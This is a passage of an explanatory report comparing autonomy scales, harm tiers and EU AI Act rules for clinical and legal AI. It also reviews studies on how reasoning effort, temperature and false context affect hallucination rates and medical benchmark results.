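*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of medical agents, uses three levels of autonomy: assisted, cooperative and fully autonomous. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) offers a scoring system for agents that organisations build themselves, which includes a score for human supervision.

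Suppose a clinic's software prepares blood-thinner renewals and hands unusual cases to a doctor. The clinic could have a doctor approve every renewal, or let the software send the ordinary ones and have doctors review them weekly. On a fair reading, the scales place the two arrangements as follows.

| Scale | Doctor approves each renewal | Software sends, doctors review weekly |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
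| Feng and colleagues | L4 | L4 |
| Liu and Liu | A2 | A3 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 2 of 3 | No clear place |
| Liu and colleagues (ARC) | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

An L4 agent asks for approval under conditions that someone sets beforehand. Those conditions can cover every renewal or only the unusual ones, so L4 doesn't capture the difference that matters most to patients. The scale from Zhu and colleagues instead leaves a wide gap between its second and third levels. At the second, a clinician reviews the output before any clinical action. At the third, the agent runs an entire workflow, from checking the quality of a scan to scheduling the follow-up. They report that no current system fully reaches the third level. A narrow service that sends routine renewals by itself is beyond the second level but far short of the third.

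ARC scores the first arrangement 1 for supervision because a person approves every action, but it also converts Feng's L4 to medium risk. A vendor's claim that its product "operates at level 2" therefore means little unless the vendor names the scale.

Even the meaning of "autonomous" varies. The American Medical Association maintains the billing codes that US clinics use. National Law Review's *American Medical Association's New AI Billing Codes Draw Nursing Opposition* explains that these codes classify AI services as assistive, augmentative or autonomous by how much clinical work the algorithm does. Software that interprets a heart tracing could count as autonomous for billing even if a doctor decides what to do about the result. A billing code is also separate from clearance by the US device regulator.

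*Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a paper on robots in clinical care, argues that a single label hides such differences. It proposes reporting what the robot can sense, plan and do, what the AI can recommend, how far the workflow runs without input, and who approves high-risk actions and remains accountable. The biopsy workflow of Jia and colleagues is also hard to describe with a single label, because the tool may report some normal slides alone but only assists the pathologist on others. Liu and Liu's scale can describe it if the clinic treats "report a slide when both checks are normal" and "report any other slide" as separate actions.

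### Tiers by possible harm

An autonomy level does not measure how bad an error would be. *Self-regulating the use of large language models in clinical practice* (Mohammad et al., 2026), a comment in BMJ Health & Care Informatics, sorts clinical uses into four tiers by potential harm.

Their low-risk tier includes patient education, appointment scheduling and billing queries. The safeguards are local procedures, approved prompts, and a person's sign-off before content leaves the organisation. The moderate tier covers tools that inform care without determining treatment, such as record summaries and drug interaction warnings. A clinician must confirm the output before it is used in care, staff need training in automation bias, and the organisation keeps logs and reviews quality periodically.

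The high-risk tier covers uses that directly influence important decisions, including individual treatment recommendations, discharge summaries and automated replies to patients about their care plans. For these, Mohammad and colleagues ask for formal clinical validation, a defined intended use, approval by several disciplines, continuous monitoring and control over model updates. Their critical tier includes autonomous diagnosis, autonomous prescribing and mental health chatbots without a clinician's oversight. They strongly discourage routine use of these systems without extensive regulatory approval, safety trials, explicit consent, real-time human override and independent monitoring.

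The tiers seem sensible in outline, but their boundaries cause problems. A general leaflet on painkillers counts as patient education, so it is low-risk, while an automated reply telling a woman on apixaban whether she may take ibuprofen is high-risk, though the wording might be almost identical. The critical tier also includes all autonomous prescribing, so Utah's acne creams are in the same tier as blood thinners. If a person must sign off every low-risk message, then on the earlier invented figures a clinic would pay more to check its appointment reminders than the checks are worth, whereas it could approve the template once.

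*A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care* defines three tiers by the consequences of an error, the reversibility of the decision and the human judgement required. It states that a model's sophistication does not determine the tier, and that the same output may be acceptable in one setting but not in another. This approach fits the apixaban example better than a list of task names does.

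Several schemes combine harm with autonomy. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* treats them as two axes because two tools with equal autonomy can differ greatly in impact, such as one that writes a summary for internal administration and one that explains consent to a trial participant. It applies the strictest validation to high-impact uses and to any system that comes close to acting alone on eligibility, safety or regulatory documents.

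*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* goes further and denies that risk rises steadily with autonomy, again using the example of administrative software that requests authorisation from insurers. The chapter treats the delay between an action and its discovery as the relevant safety variable. Delay cannot be the only variable, because a clinic might discover a wrong reminder and a wrong blood thinner equally late, yet the harm would be very different.

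ARC scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including supervision, authority to act, reach into other systems, number of people affected, reversibility and sensitivity of data. An agent is low-risk if every score is 1 and the average is below 1.5. It is high-risk if any score is 3 or if it operates at Feng's L5. Liu and colleagues chose this rule so that averaging would not hide a severe risk, and they use the average to separate medium from low risk.

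The average has no effect, however. It can't reach 1.5 unless some score is at least 2, so an agent's highest score alone determines its tier. Since regulated data scores 3, almost any system that reads patient records is high-risk under ARC. An appointment reminder that draws on those records is in the same tier as a blood-thinner renewal. The tier therefore doesn't help a clinic match authority to stakes, and the individual scores are more informative.

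The AMA's framework for agentic AI, released on 13 October 2026, is a set of questions for healthcare providers. Kallur, summarising it in The National Law Review, notes that it binds nobody and quotes its central principle, that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". Providers should ask:

- What clinical function does the AI perform, for which patients and in what setting?
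- What evidence shows that it can perform the function, and what happens if it fails?
- What may it do, under what conditions and with what oversight?
- Who is responsible for its risks and outcomes?

The consequences of failure should determine how rigorously the evidence is reviewed, and providers should revisit the second and third questions regularly. This is consistent with an AMA policy that bases oversight on risk of harm and benefit, with the level of automation as one factor among several. Providers still have to decide how much evidence to require for each level of authority.

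Each party's responsibility depends on its authority, control, knowledge of the risks, and ability to prevent harm. A doctor who approves 200 renewals in an afternoon has the authority to stop each one but may have little ability to spot the bad ones. Some of the responsibility would then move to the clinic that set the workload and to the vendor that knew the error rate.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets legally binding risk tiers. It bans a few practices and imposes detailed duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways.

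One route to high-risk status is through product law. AI that is itself a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if EU device rules require an outside body to assess it before sale. Those rules require such an assessment for most software that supplies information for diagnosis or treatment decisions, so renewal software would probably be high-risk, but an ordinary appointment reminder would not.

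An AI system can also be classed as high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act. The health-related uses include sorting emergency patients by urgency, evaluating eligibility for public healthcare services, and assessing risk and setting prices for health insurance. For justice, the list covers AI that helps a court research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a set of facts. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration.

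A law firm's research software is not on the list. The same program could therefore be high-risk in a judge's chambers and outside the tier in a lawyer's office, although it might invent the same precedent in both. The reason for the difference is that the opposing lawyer and the judge have a chance to catch a false precedent in a brief, while one in a judgment binds the parties unless somebody appeals. A false precedent in a brief can still harm the client.

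A system on the Annex III list escapes the tier if it poses no significant risk of harm and does one of four limited jobs:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type.
- It improves work that a person has already completed, for example by polishing the language.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper review.
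- It prepares material for an assessment, for example by indexing or translating a file.

The developer must document why the exemption applies. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles individuals, which in EU law includes automated evaluation of a person's health, so emergency triage software is unlikely to qualify. It also does not cover medical devices that product law places in the tier.

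The preparatory exemption is hard to apply in a courthouse. Software that indexes the case file and software that selects the five most relevant precedents both prepare material for the judge, but selecting precedents is also legal research, which the Act lists as high-risk. The selection matters because the judge may never see the precedents the software leaves out.

Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand a system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output correctly, disregard, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. These people must also stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it. Oversight must be in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence,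 training and authority.

An A3 system could comply with Article 14 without a person approving each case, as long as someone can watch it and intervene. But being able to stop the next renewal does little for a patient who has already taken the medication from the last one. The Act also does not specify how much oversight each degree of autonomy needs, a gap that *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* finds in existing governance frameworks generally.

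The high-risk duties will not apply until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### Gaps in the schemes

None of these scales or tiers sets a level of reasoning effort or creativity, and none of ARC's twelve dimensions covers either setting. Mohammad and colleagues come closest on creativity, since they ask for approved prompts and put generated text such as discharge summaries and consent forms in the high-risk tier.

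Zhu and colleagues connect reasoning with autonomy. They say a system becomes ready for more autonomy as more agents work together, as each agent repeats its cycle of reasoning, action and reflection more deeply, and as the system gains more tools and data. This describes what a developer would build, so it doesn't follow that a clinic should give more authority to whichever system thinks longest. Dayos, the Singapore software firm, did the reverse with its IT requests.

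All the schemes are proposals or rules, and none of the publications tests whether matching autonomy to stakes reduces harm. Liu and Liu state that their worked examples do not show that a system is reliable or that delegated action is safe. They call for independent evaluation of whether different people assign the same level, whether the scheme is feasible, how much work it creates and how it affects care. The dental scale has not yet been validated, and the intensive-care framework relies on expert judgement because no prospective trials in intensive care were available.

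To test these schemes properly, researchers would give similar clinics the same software, have some set its authority by a published scale and others by a single fixed rule, and count harmful errors and patients who waited too long. Until someone does this, the case for the schemes rests on the reasoning behind them and on separate evidence about models and reviewers.

### Two permission records

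Using the schemes can still make an organisation decide things in advance. The records below are for an invented clinic that renews blood thinners and an invented law firm that files court briefs. They use ARC's scores and Liu and Liu's levels, which transfer fairly easily to law.

Both tasks are in ARC's highest tier. The renewal software reads regulated health data and contacts an outside pharmacy. The brief software queries an outside legal database, and its work becomes public when the firm files it. ARC's controls for this tier include third-party validation, so both organisations should have an outsider test the software before they use it, but they cannot use the tier to decide which actions to permit.

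| Level | Blood-thinner renewal | Court brief |
|---|---|---|
| A0, inform | Show the medication list, pharmacy history and laboratory results | Search the database and summarise judgments |
| A1, advise | Flag an overdue kidney test or an interacting drug | Suggest arguments and authorities |
| A2, act after approval | Prepare the renewal, and send it once a named doctor approves | Assemble the brief, and file it once the responsible lawyer approves |
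| A3, act within limits | Invite the patient to book an overdue blood test | Nothing |
| Not permitted | Change a dose, switch a drug or start a new one | Send anything outside the firm without approval |

The clinic can allow one action at A3 because an unnecessary invitation takes only a phone call's worth of the patient's time. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* recommends placing human oversight before high-consequence or irreversible actions instead of adding a nominal review at the end. In both records, the A2 approval comes at the last point before harm can begin. A lawyer's professional duties apply regardless of what the firm's record permits.

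The records also need to cover what the scales omit. The clinic uses only the model version and reasoning setting it tested. The firm lets the software phrase arguments freely but requires it to copy quotations word for word from the retrieved judgment.

**Escalation.** *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* calls for explicit thresholds that separate automatic actions from those that need confirmation and those that must go to a clinician. The renewal software stops and refers the patient for a consultation if there is no kidney result from the past year, the latest result has changed by more than a set amount, or the pharmacy history shows a gap or a new interacting drug. It does the same if a bleed, ulcer or pregnancy is reported. Any one of these triggers the referral, regardless of the software's confidence level, and the doctor receives the case without a ready-made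 order to approve.

The software for briefs returns a passage to the lawyer if a cited judgment is not in the database, a quotation differs from the original, or a later court has overruled the judgment. It is not allowed to add authorities on the day of filing, when the lawyer has the least time to read them.

**Audit.** A second doctor rechecks a random 5% of approved renewals and, for the first three months, all approved renewals for patients with kidney disease. The clinic also plants faulty drafts among the real ones to measure how many the doctors catch, and a block keeps the planted drafts from reaching the pharmacy. It needs a fair number of planted drafts to estimate the catch rate well. If doctors catch 12 of 20, the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%, while 60 of 100 narrows the range to about 50–70%.

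At the law firm, a second lawyer opens every cited authority in one out of every ten filed briefs. That lawyer also searches for important decisions the brief left out, since checking the citations will not find them.

**Withdrawal.** *Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents*, a guide for computer-security managers, suggests naming an accountable person for each workflow, setting a trigger for reconsidering a level, such as two reversals of the AI's actions in a quarter, and giving every level an expiry date. Under the guide, expired permissions can fall back to approval before action. Renewal software at A2 already needs approval before it acts, so under the clinic's record it falls to A1 after six months unless the medical director renews the permission.

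It falls to A1 sooner if a harmful renewal reaches a patient or if doctors catch fewer than 60% of the planted errors. Under the invented figures used earlier, a lower catch rate would leave more than two harmful errors in every thousand renewals. A failed laboratory connection suspends A2 immediately. A new model, a changed reasoning setting or an added tool suspends it until the clinic repeats its tests.

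If a filed brief contains even one false citation, the firm stops letting the software assemble and file briefs. The software may still search and suggest while the firm finds out how the citation got through.

The clinic also records what would justify a move up to A3, which is the roughly 6,000 error-free renewals calculated earlier. At 50 renewals each working day, that would take about six months. If its doctors catch only 60% of errors, the clinic would need about 10,000 renewals with no detected errors, which would take 40 weeks, and the permission would come up for renewal before the clinic had enough evidence.

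## Tests of whether more reasoning or more creativity changes error rates

Under its record, the invented clinic suspends its renewal software whenever someone changes the reasoning setting, because the change might alter the error rate. Experiments can show whether it does if they change only one setting and keep the model and the task the same. The episode that did most to link reasoning with error in public debate did not meet these conditions.

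### The o3 and o4-mini episode

In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models, meaning models trained to write out intermediate working before they answer. In its system card, a report on the models' tests and risks, OpenAI compared them with o1, an earlier reasoning model, on PersonQA, a set of questions about people that can be answered from public facts. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced the figures on his blog.

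| PersonQA | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| Hallucination rate | 16% | 33% | 48% |

Commentators took this to mean that such models were inventive but unsuited to law firms. TechSpot warned that a model that fabricates facts could put errors into legal contracts or financial reports. It also reported that Kian Katanforoosh, who teaches at Stanford, rated o3 highly for programming but complained that it often produced broken website links.

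If the accuracy and hallucination rows are both shares of all the questions, o1 gave neither a right answer nor a hallucination on 37% of them, while o3 did so on 8%. Per hundred questions, o3 gave 12 more right answers than o1 and 17 more wrong ones. This fits OpenAI's explanation, quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s leading models keep making things up*, that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", both accurate and inaccurate. OpenAI added that the cause needed more research. It attributed o4-mini's result to size, because smaller models know less about the world. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because o3-mini, another small model, had hallucinated on only 14.8% of the questions.

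The episode is weak evidence about how reasoning effort affects error rates. All these models reason before they answer, and o3 differed from o1 both in its training and in how it used its reasoning. Willison doubted that the result deserved dozens of headlines, and noted that OpenAI seemed to have shared no further details of the test.

Studies disagree on whether training a model to reason makes it hallucinate more. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research. One study found fewer hallucinations when developers first trained a model on worked examples and then rewarded it for correct answers, but more when they used only one of the two stages. Another found that the reward stage often increased hallucinations even after training on worked examples. A clinic cannot change how a vendor trained its model, but it can often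 choose the reasoning effort setting, which researchers can test directly.

### Why longer reasoning might help, and why it might not

For patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, the usual US rule is to halve the dose of apixaban if the patient meets at least two of three criteria: age 80 or older, weight 60 kg or less, and blood creatinine of at least 1.5 mg/dL, a sign of weak kidneys. A model that answers immediately may take account of the patient's age but miss her weight. It is more likely to get the dose right if it writes out each criterion, checks it against the record and counts how many are met, because it already has all the facts and the difficulty is in combining them.

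Hu and colleagues report that models reason better if they set sub-goals, verify steps, backtrack, and work backwards from the goal. They also report evidence that self-checking while answering rarely changes the answer a model already has. Examples of self-checking seem more useful in training, where they make a model's first attempt more likely to be right. A line such as "let me double-check the dose" in a model's working is therefore poor evidence that the check was useful.

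Some questions cannot be worked out at all. The page on which a judgment begins in a law report follows from no general rule, so a model either absorbed it in training or did not. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, call such items arbitrary facts and show that reasoning alone cannot supply them. Let A be the correct answer to a question, M the trained model, and Y the answer it gives after reasoning. Y can depend on A only through what M already contains, so

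I(A; Y) ≤ I(A; M),

where I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. More working changes how the model gets from M to Y, but cannot raise the limit on the right.

The limit leaves some room for improvement. A model may contain a fact that a quick answer leaves out, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some reasoning can be better than none. The argument also does not apply when the model can search a database, because the search adds new information.

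Models may guess instead of admitting they don't know an answer partly because of how developers score them, according to an argument by Kalai and colleagues that Zhao's team cites. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about common tests, which give no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns none, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Training or selecting models on such scores therefore favors guessing.

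If a test deducts k points for a wrong answer, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds k/(1 + k). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of one point and 90% for a penalty of nine. It is a form of Chow's rule for declining to answer. A test without a penalty rewards guessing as if errors did no harm, so it is poorly suited to decisions about blood thinners.

### Effort and questions of fact

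Zhao and colleagues tested these ideas on 14 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They used three sets of factual questions and gave the models no documents or search tools. If a model had an effort setting or a limit on the length of its reasoning, they raised it. They kept the other models reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever one was about to stop. They told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know".

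A second AI model graded each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and it disagreed with human graders on 2 of 300 sampled cases. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answered correctly, and the hallucination ratio is the share it answered incorrectly. A model can therefore raise both by attempting more questions.

Longer reasoning improved accuracy little for most models. o4-mini's reasoning grew more than eightfold in length with almost no change in accuracy. On FRAMES, a set of questions that require combining several facts, GPT-5 gained 3–5 points between low and medium effort but nothing more at high effort. The two Gemini models gained from longer reasoning, mainly because the lowest limits had cut them off before they finished.

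Hallucinations often increased. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the ratio rose by about 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, a small model that anyone can download. It rose by more than 15 points for GPT-5 mini, which Zhao's team tested without the instruction about being sure because with it the model declined to answer over 80% of the questions. But Grok-3 mini's ratio fell on all three sets, by between 1.7 and 8 points.

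Whether hallucinations rose or fell with more effort, the main change was in how often the models answered. On SimpleQA, 95% of gpt-oss-20b's new hallucinations were on questions it had declined at lower effort. When extra effort removed one of Grok-3 mini's hallucinations, the model switched to declining in 93% of cases and to the correct answer in 7%.

Zhao and colleagues also found signs of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for a belief already held. In one example, gpt-oss-20b guessed that a scientist had received an honour "maybe in 2005", added invented supporting details, and ended up "fairly sure" of the wrong year. Across its wrong answers on SimpleQA, the final answer first appeared 46% of the way through the reasoning at low effort, but 17% of the way through at high effort. However, the high-effort reasoning was over eight times as long, so the wrong answer probably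 appeared later in absolute terms, and the model then kept returning to it.

This matters to a clinic if its renewal software refers a patient whenever the model answers "I don't know." Raising the effort may turn some of those referrals into decisions, and some of the decisions will be wrong. The fixed triggers in the clinic's record, such as a missing kidney test, do not have this weakness.

### Effort in medical tests

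Medical questions often combine recall with inference, and higher reasoning effort has a better record on them. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran 61 models through a large suite of medical tests and varied the effort setting for the two gpt-oss models. The scores below cover the 19 tests with checkable answers, such as exam questions and medical calculations. They are win rates, which rank models against each other across tests, not percentages of correct answers.

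| Win rate | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.552 | 0.577 | 0.587 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.482 | 0.520 | 0.536 |

Both models improved with each increase in reasoning effort on nearly every test. One of the two exceptions came from Med-HALT, a test designed to detect medical hallucinations. The larger model used about 15 times as much computing time at high effort as at low effort, but it still cost less than a tenth of a cent per question, so price is no reason for a clinic to avoid high effort.

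Training a model to reason had less consistent effects than raising reasoning effort. The reasoning version of Qwen3 30B scored 0.559, compared with 0.532 for the ordinary version, but the smallest Ministral model's score fell from 0.393 to 0.374 with reasoning training.

Warner and colleagues also noticed that models write more when they get a question wrong. Hard questions probably lead to both the long working and the wrong answers. The extra working is a less likely cause of the errors, because raising the reasoning effort improved scores overall. Unusually long working might then be a useful reason to send a case to a doctor, although Warner and colleagues did not test this.

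Exam questions are cleaner than medical records, which may contain an outdated protocol or a patient's mistaken belief. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to false information. Each model answered a multiple-choice question, then answered it again with an added sentence that supported a wrong option, for instance by citing a guideline that does not exist.

Their main measure is the share of initially correct answers that became incorrect after the false sentence. It excludes questions the model initially got wrong, so a model can answer more questions correctly at first and still be more easily misled. The last column below combines this measure with initial accuracy to estimate the share of all questions that a model answered correctly both times.

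| Model and change in effort | Correct on original question | Correct answers then lost | Correct both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, none to medium | 74.9% → 81.3% | 39.6% → 36.1% | 45% → 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low to high | 83.1% → 83.5% | 61.7% → 65.0% | 32% → 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, minimal to medium | 71.0% → 77.6% | 37.5% → 54.0% | 44% → 36% |

With more reasoning, GPT-5.4 became more accurate and harder to mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also became harder to mislead, losing 39.9% of its correct answers at medium reasoning effort compared with 42.6% at low. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained almost no accuracy and lost more of its correct answers. The most worrying case is Flash-Lite, a smaller and cheaper Gemini model. Its accuracy rose by 6.6 points, but it also became much easier to mislead, which an ordinary exam would not measure.

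Averaged across models, most of the lost answers moved to the option that the false sentence supported, so the models were mainly accepting the claim and not just becoming confused. Gemini 3.1 Pro's losses at high effort hardly changed (63.0% compared with 63.8%) when Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite the false sentences for 600 questions. This suggests that the sentences didn't persuade Gemini 3.1 Pro mainly because a Gemini model had written the originals. Why the two companies' models respond differently to extra effort is unknown.

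Other changes had larger effects than effort did. A warning that added context might be false reduced losses by 10 to 14 points in the three models Zhou's team tested it on. When the team let Gemini 3.1 Pro plan web searches, read pages and check its sources, its losses on questions from one especially hard exam fell from 81.5% to 16.1%. With the same tools, Flash-Lite still lost 40.7%. The stronger model was therefore far safer against false premises when it worked as an agent, at least with read-only tools.

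More reasoning can also lead a model to report nonexistent errors. For *MedFact*, He, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected 2,116 Chinese medical texts, half correct and half containing a single error. Models had to say whether each text contained an error and, if so, where. The researchers made two mid-sized models reason for longer by adding "Wait", and concluded that this caused the models to invent errors.

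The scores they report for this experiment are less clear. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that contain an error with the share of errors that the model flags. When the models judged whether a text contained an error, F1 rose from 0.594 to 0.600 for one model and fell from 0.635 to 0.628 for the other. Changes this small, in opposite directions, do not show much by themselves.

Stronger evidence comes from a related experiment in which several copies of a model debated each text. DeepSeek-R1 alone caught 91% of the texts with errors, but its published scores imply that it also flagged about 75% of the correct ones. With debate, it caught 96% of the texts with errors and flagged about 84% of the correct ones. Retrieving three related reference texts lowered both rates, to 87% of the texts with errors and about 49% of the correct ones.

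These rates would be lower on ordinary documents, because He and colleagues had removed the texts that all seven models in a panel judged correctly. The reference texts also came from the same collection as the test, and documents from general medical authorities helped much less. Still, the direction of the change matters to anyone who uses a second model as a reviewer, because lawyers will soon ignore a citation checker that questions most of their firm's sound citations.

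### Temperature

Temperature is the most direct control over creativity. For three candidate words with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the rescaling described earlier gives word i, at temperature T, the probability

qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / (p₁^(1/T) + p₂^(1/T) + p₃^(1/T)).

Suppose a model is completing the sentence "Apixaban is usually taken … daily" and gives "once" a higher probability than the correct word, "twice".

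| Temperature | "once" | "twice" (correct) | "thrice" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% |

Lowering the temperature makes this model wrong more often, and at zero it is wrong every time. If the correct answer, "twice", had been the one with a 60% probability, lowering the temperature would have raised the model's chance of being right from 60% to 78%, and then to 100% at zero. A low temperature therefore reduces errors when the model's most likely answer is correct and increases them otherwise.

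At a temperature of exactly zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the most likely word instead. This makes the output repeatable, apart from small numerical differences between computers. A reviewer can then reproduce a faulty draft, which is useful for audits, but every patient with the same details also receives the same mistake. Ten runs of the apixaban sentence at zero would all produce "once", whereas ten runs at a temperature of 1 would probably differ and so reveal the model's uncertainty.

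In *Shakespearean Sparks*, He, Zhang and Cheng (2025) measured hallucination and creativity on trivia questions that have at least three acceptable answers. They ran each question 50 times, using the share of wrong responses to measure hallucination and the number of distinct correct answers to measure creativity. Both measures rose when they raised the temperature of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, from 0.6 to 1.0.

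This supports the popular view, but only over a narrow range. Listing several correct answers to a trivia question is a modest form of creativity, and the number of answers is likely to rise whenever sampling becomes more random. The comparison went no lower than 0.6, so it cannot show whether a law firm would gain anything by going from 0.6 to zero.

Warner and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on randomness in medicine. They ran three leading models repeatedly on M-ARC, a small set of medical questions. When the questions were unchanged, each model's best and worst runs differed by only 2 or 3 percentage points. Shuffling the answer options produced a difference of 11 points for Grok 4 and 5 for each of the other two. For Grok 4 at least, this irrelevant change mattered much more than chance did. Individual answers can still change between runs without affecting the total if the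 changes cancel out. The experiment also did not vary the temperature, so it does not show what a different setting would do.

### Inventiveness from training and instructions

Temperature only reshapes the probabilities that training produced. If training has made a model likely to complete an argument with an authoritative precedent, whether or not one exists, the model can invent a precedent even at zero temperature. It can also produce a new and sound argument at zero temperature if that is the most likely continuation.

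Training a model to reason may even reduce the variety of its answers. Hu and colleagues cite several studies in which rewarding correct answers narrowed the range of solutions a model produced, though in another study the trained model produced solutions that the original model had lacked. These results may not apply to o3, but they are a reason to doubt that more reasoning must make a model more random.

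Instructions can also encourage or limit invention. In *Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) gave six models 100 open-ended research problems, such as devising a new method for diagnosing disease. They varied the prompts by imposing strict constraints, loosening them, supplying reference material or asking for step-by-step reasoning.

Responses counted as useful invention if they scored at least 4 out of 5 for originality and for value, and at least 3 for feasibility. They counted as defective if they had no useful novelty and contained factual errors, faulty logic or serious violations of scientific principles. Some prompts reduced defects without reducing useful invention.

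AI models did most of the scoring and people checked the classifications, but either could mistake an impressive proposal for a feasible one. Invention is also more useful in this task than in legal citation, because a proposed diagnostic method can be valuable before anyone has built it, whereas a precedent that no court has decided is worthless. The result is most relevant when a lawyer asks for possible arguments. It suggests that a law firm need not accept more factual errors to get more original ideas, but neither this experiment nor the one on trivia used clinical records or legal documents.

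### Choosing a setting for high-stakes work

More reasoning effort tended to help when a model had to combine facts, and did little when it lacked them. But with more effort, two models from one company became easier to mislead, while two from other companies became harder to mislead. Neither the stakes nor the type of task is therefore enough to determine how much reasoning to use. A clinic or law firm has to test the reasoning setting on its own work, with the model it intends to use.

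The test should count correct decisions, wrong decisions and referrals separately, because their consequences differ. In a hypothetical example, renewal software handles the same 1,000 past cases at two settings.

| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 900 | 960 |
| Wrong decisions | 10 | 20 |
| Referrals to a doctor | 90 | 20 |

High effort looks better on accuracy. It saves 70 referrals, worth $1,050 at $15 each, but adds ten errors. If the doctors decide the referred cases correctly, high effort is worth using only when an error costs less than $105. In the earlier examples, that includes the $20 reminder but not the $50,000 renewal. Higher stakes favour less reasoning here because the extra effort replaces referrals with a mixture of right and wrong answers. If it instead corrected ten wrong decisions and left the referrals unchanged, the clinic should choose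 high effort for both tasks.

The strength of the evidence that high effort is worse also depends on which cases each setting gets wrong. If all ten errors at low effort recur among the twenty at high effort, ten cases go wrong only at high effort and none only at low effort. A split this uneven would arise by chance only about once in 500 trials if the settings were equally good. If the two settings fail on entirely different cases, the split is twenty to ten. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten, so the same totals would be much weaker evidence.

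At any temperature above zero, the clinic should run each case several times, because a single run can easily miss an occasional wrong dose. Some cases should include a false or outdated statement in the record, because the higher setting would have looked better for Flash-Lite in a test on clean records alone.

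## Tests of AI on clinical and legal tasks

Testing the software on the clinic's own cases would show how often it errs on the clinic's renewals. Before buying, the clinic has to rely on published tests, and exam questions don't represent daily work well. Since 2025 researchers have built harder tests from real consultations, copies of health records and the kind of question a law partner gives an associate. In most of these tests nobody corrects the software, so they measure the chance of an error, which is p in the cost rule. A few also grade how serious the errors would be.

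### Harmful advice and missing advice

The most detailed grading of severity comes from Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) in *First, do NOHARM*, whose current version includes models from 2026. They took 100 electronic consultations from Stanford, ten from each of ten specialties, and rewrote them to protect the patients' privacy. In these consultations, a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient and the specialist answers from the record. For each case they listed the actions a doctor might plausibly take, such as ordering a urine test or starting a particular antibiotic, which gave 4,249 actions in total. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, then rated every action from 1 to 9 without seeing each other's ratings.

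On this scale, a doctor should take actions rated 7 or higher and avoid those rated 3 or lower, so omitting the former is a harm of omission and recommending the latter is a harm of commission. Neither recommending nor omitting an action rated 4 to 6 counts as a harm. The harm is mild for ratings of 3 or 7, moderate for 2 or 8, and severe for 1 or 9. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it so.

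In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had reacted badly to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab but wanted to continue. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist, and the grader found no errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion and extra medicines, which is an error of commission.

Wu and colleagues report mainly on 20 general language models and four clinical tools that retrieve medical sources before they answer. A doctor who followed the advice exactly and did nothing else could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The four clinical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

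Errors of commission, such as making up a treatment, were the minority, which suggests that invention is not the main danger. Telling a model to keep closely to its sources would do little about omissions, such as a blood test it never mentions.

The study also scored a hypothetical adviser that recommends nothing. It could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than any of the models. For a patient who would otherwise wait months for a specialist, a flawed model may therefore be better than no advice. Most patients would otherwise see a doctor, and Wu and colleagues also tested doctors.

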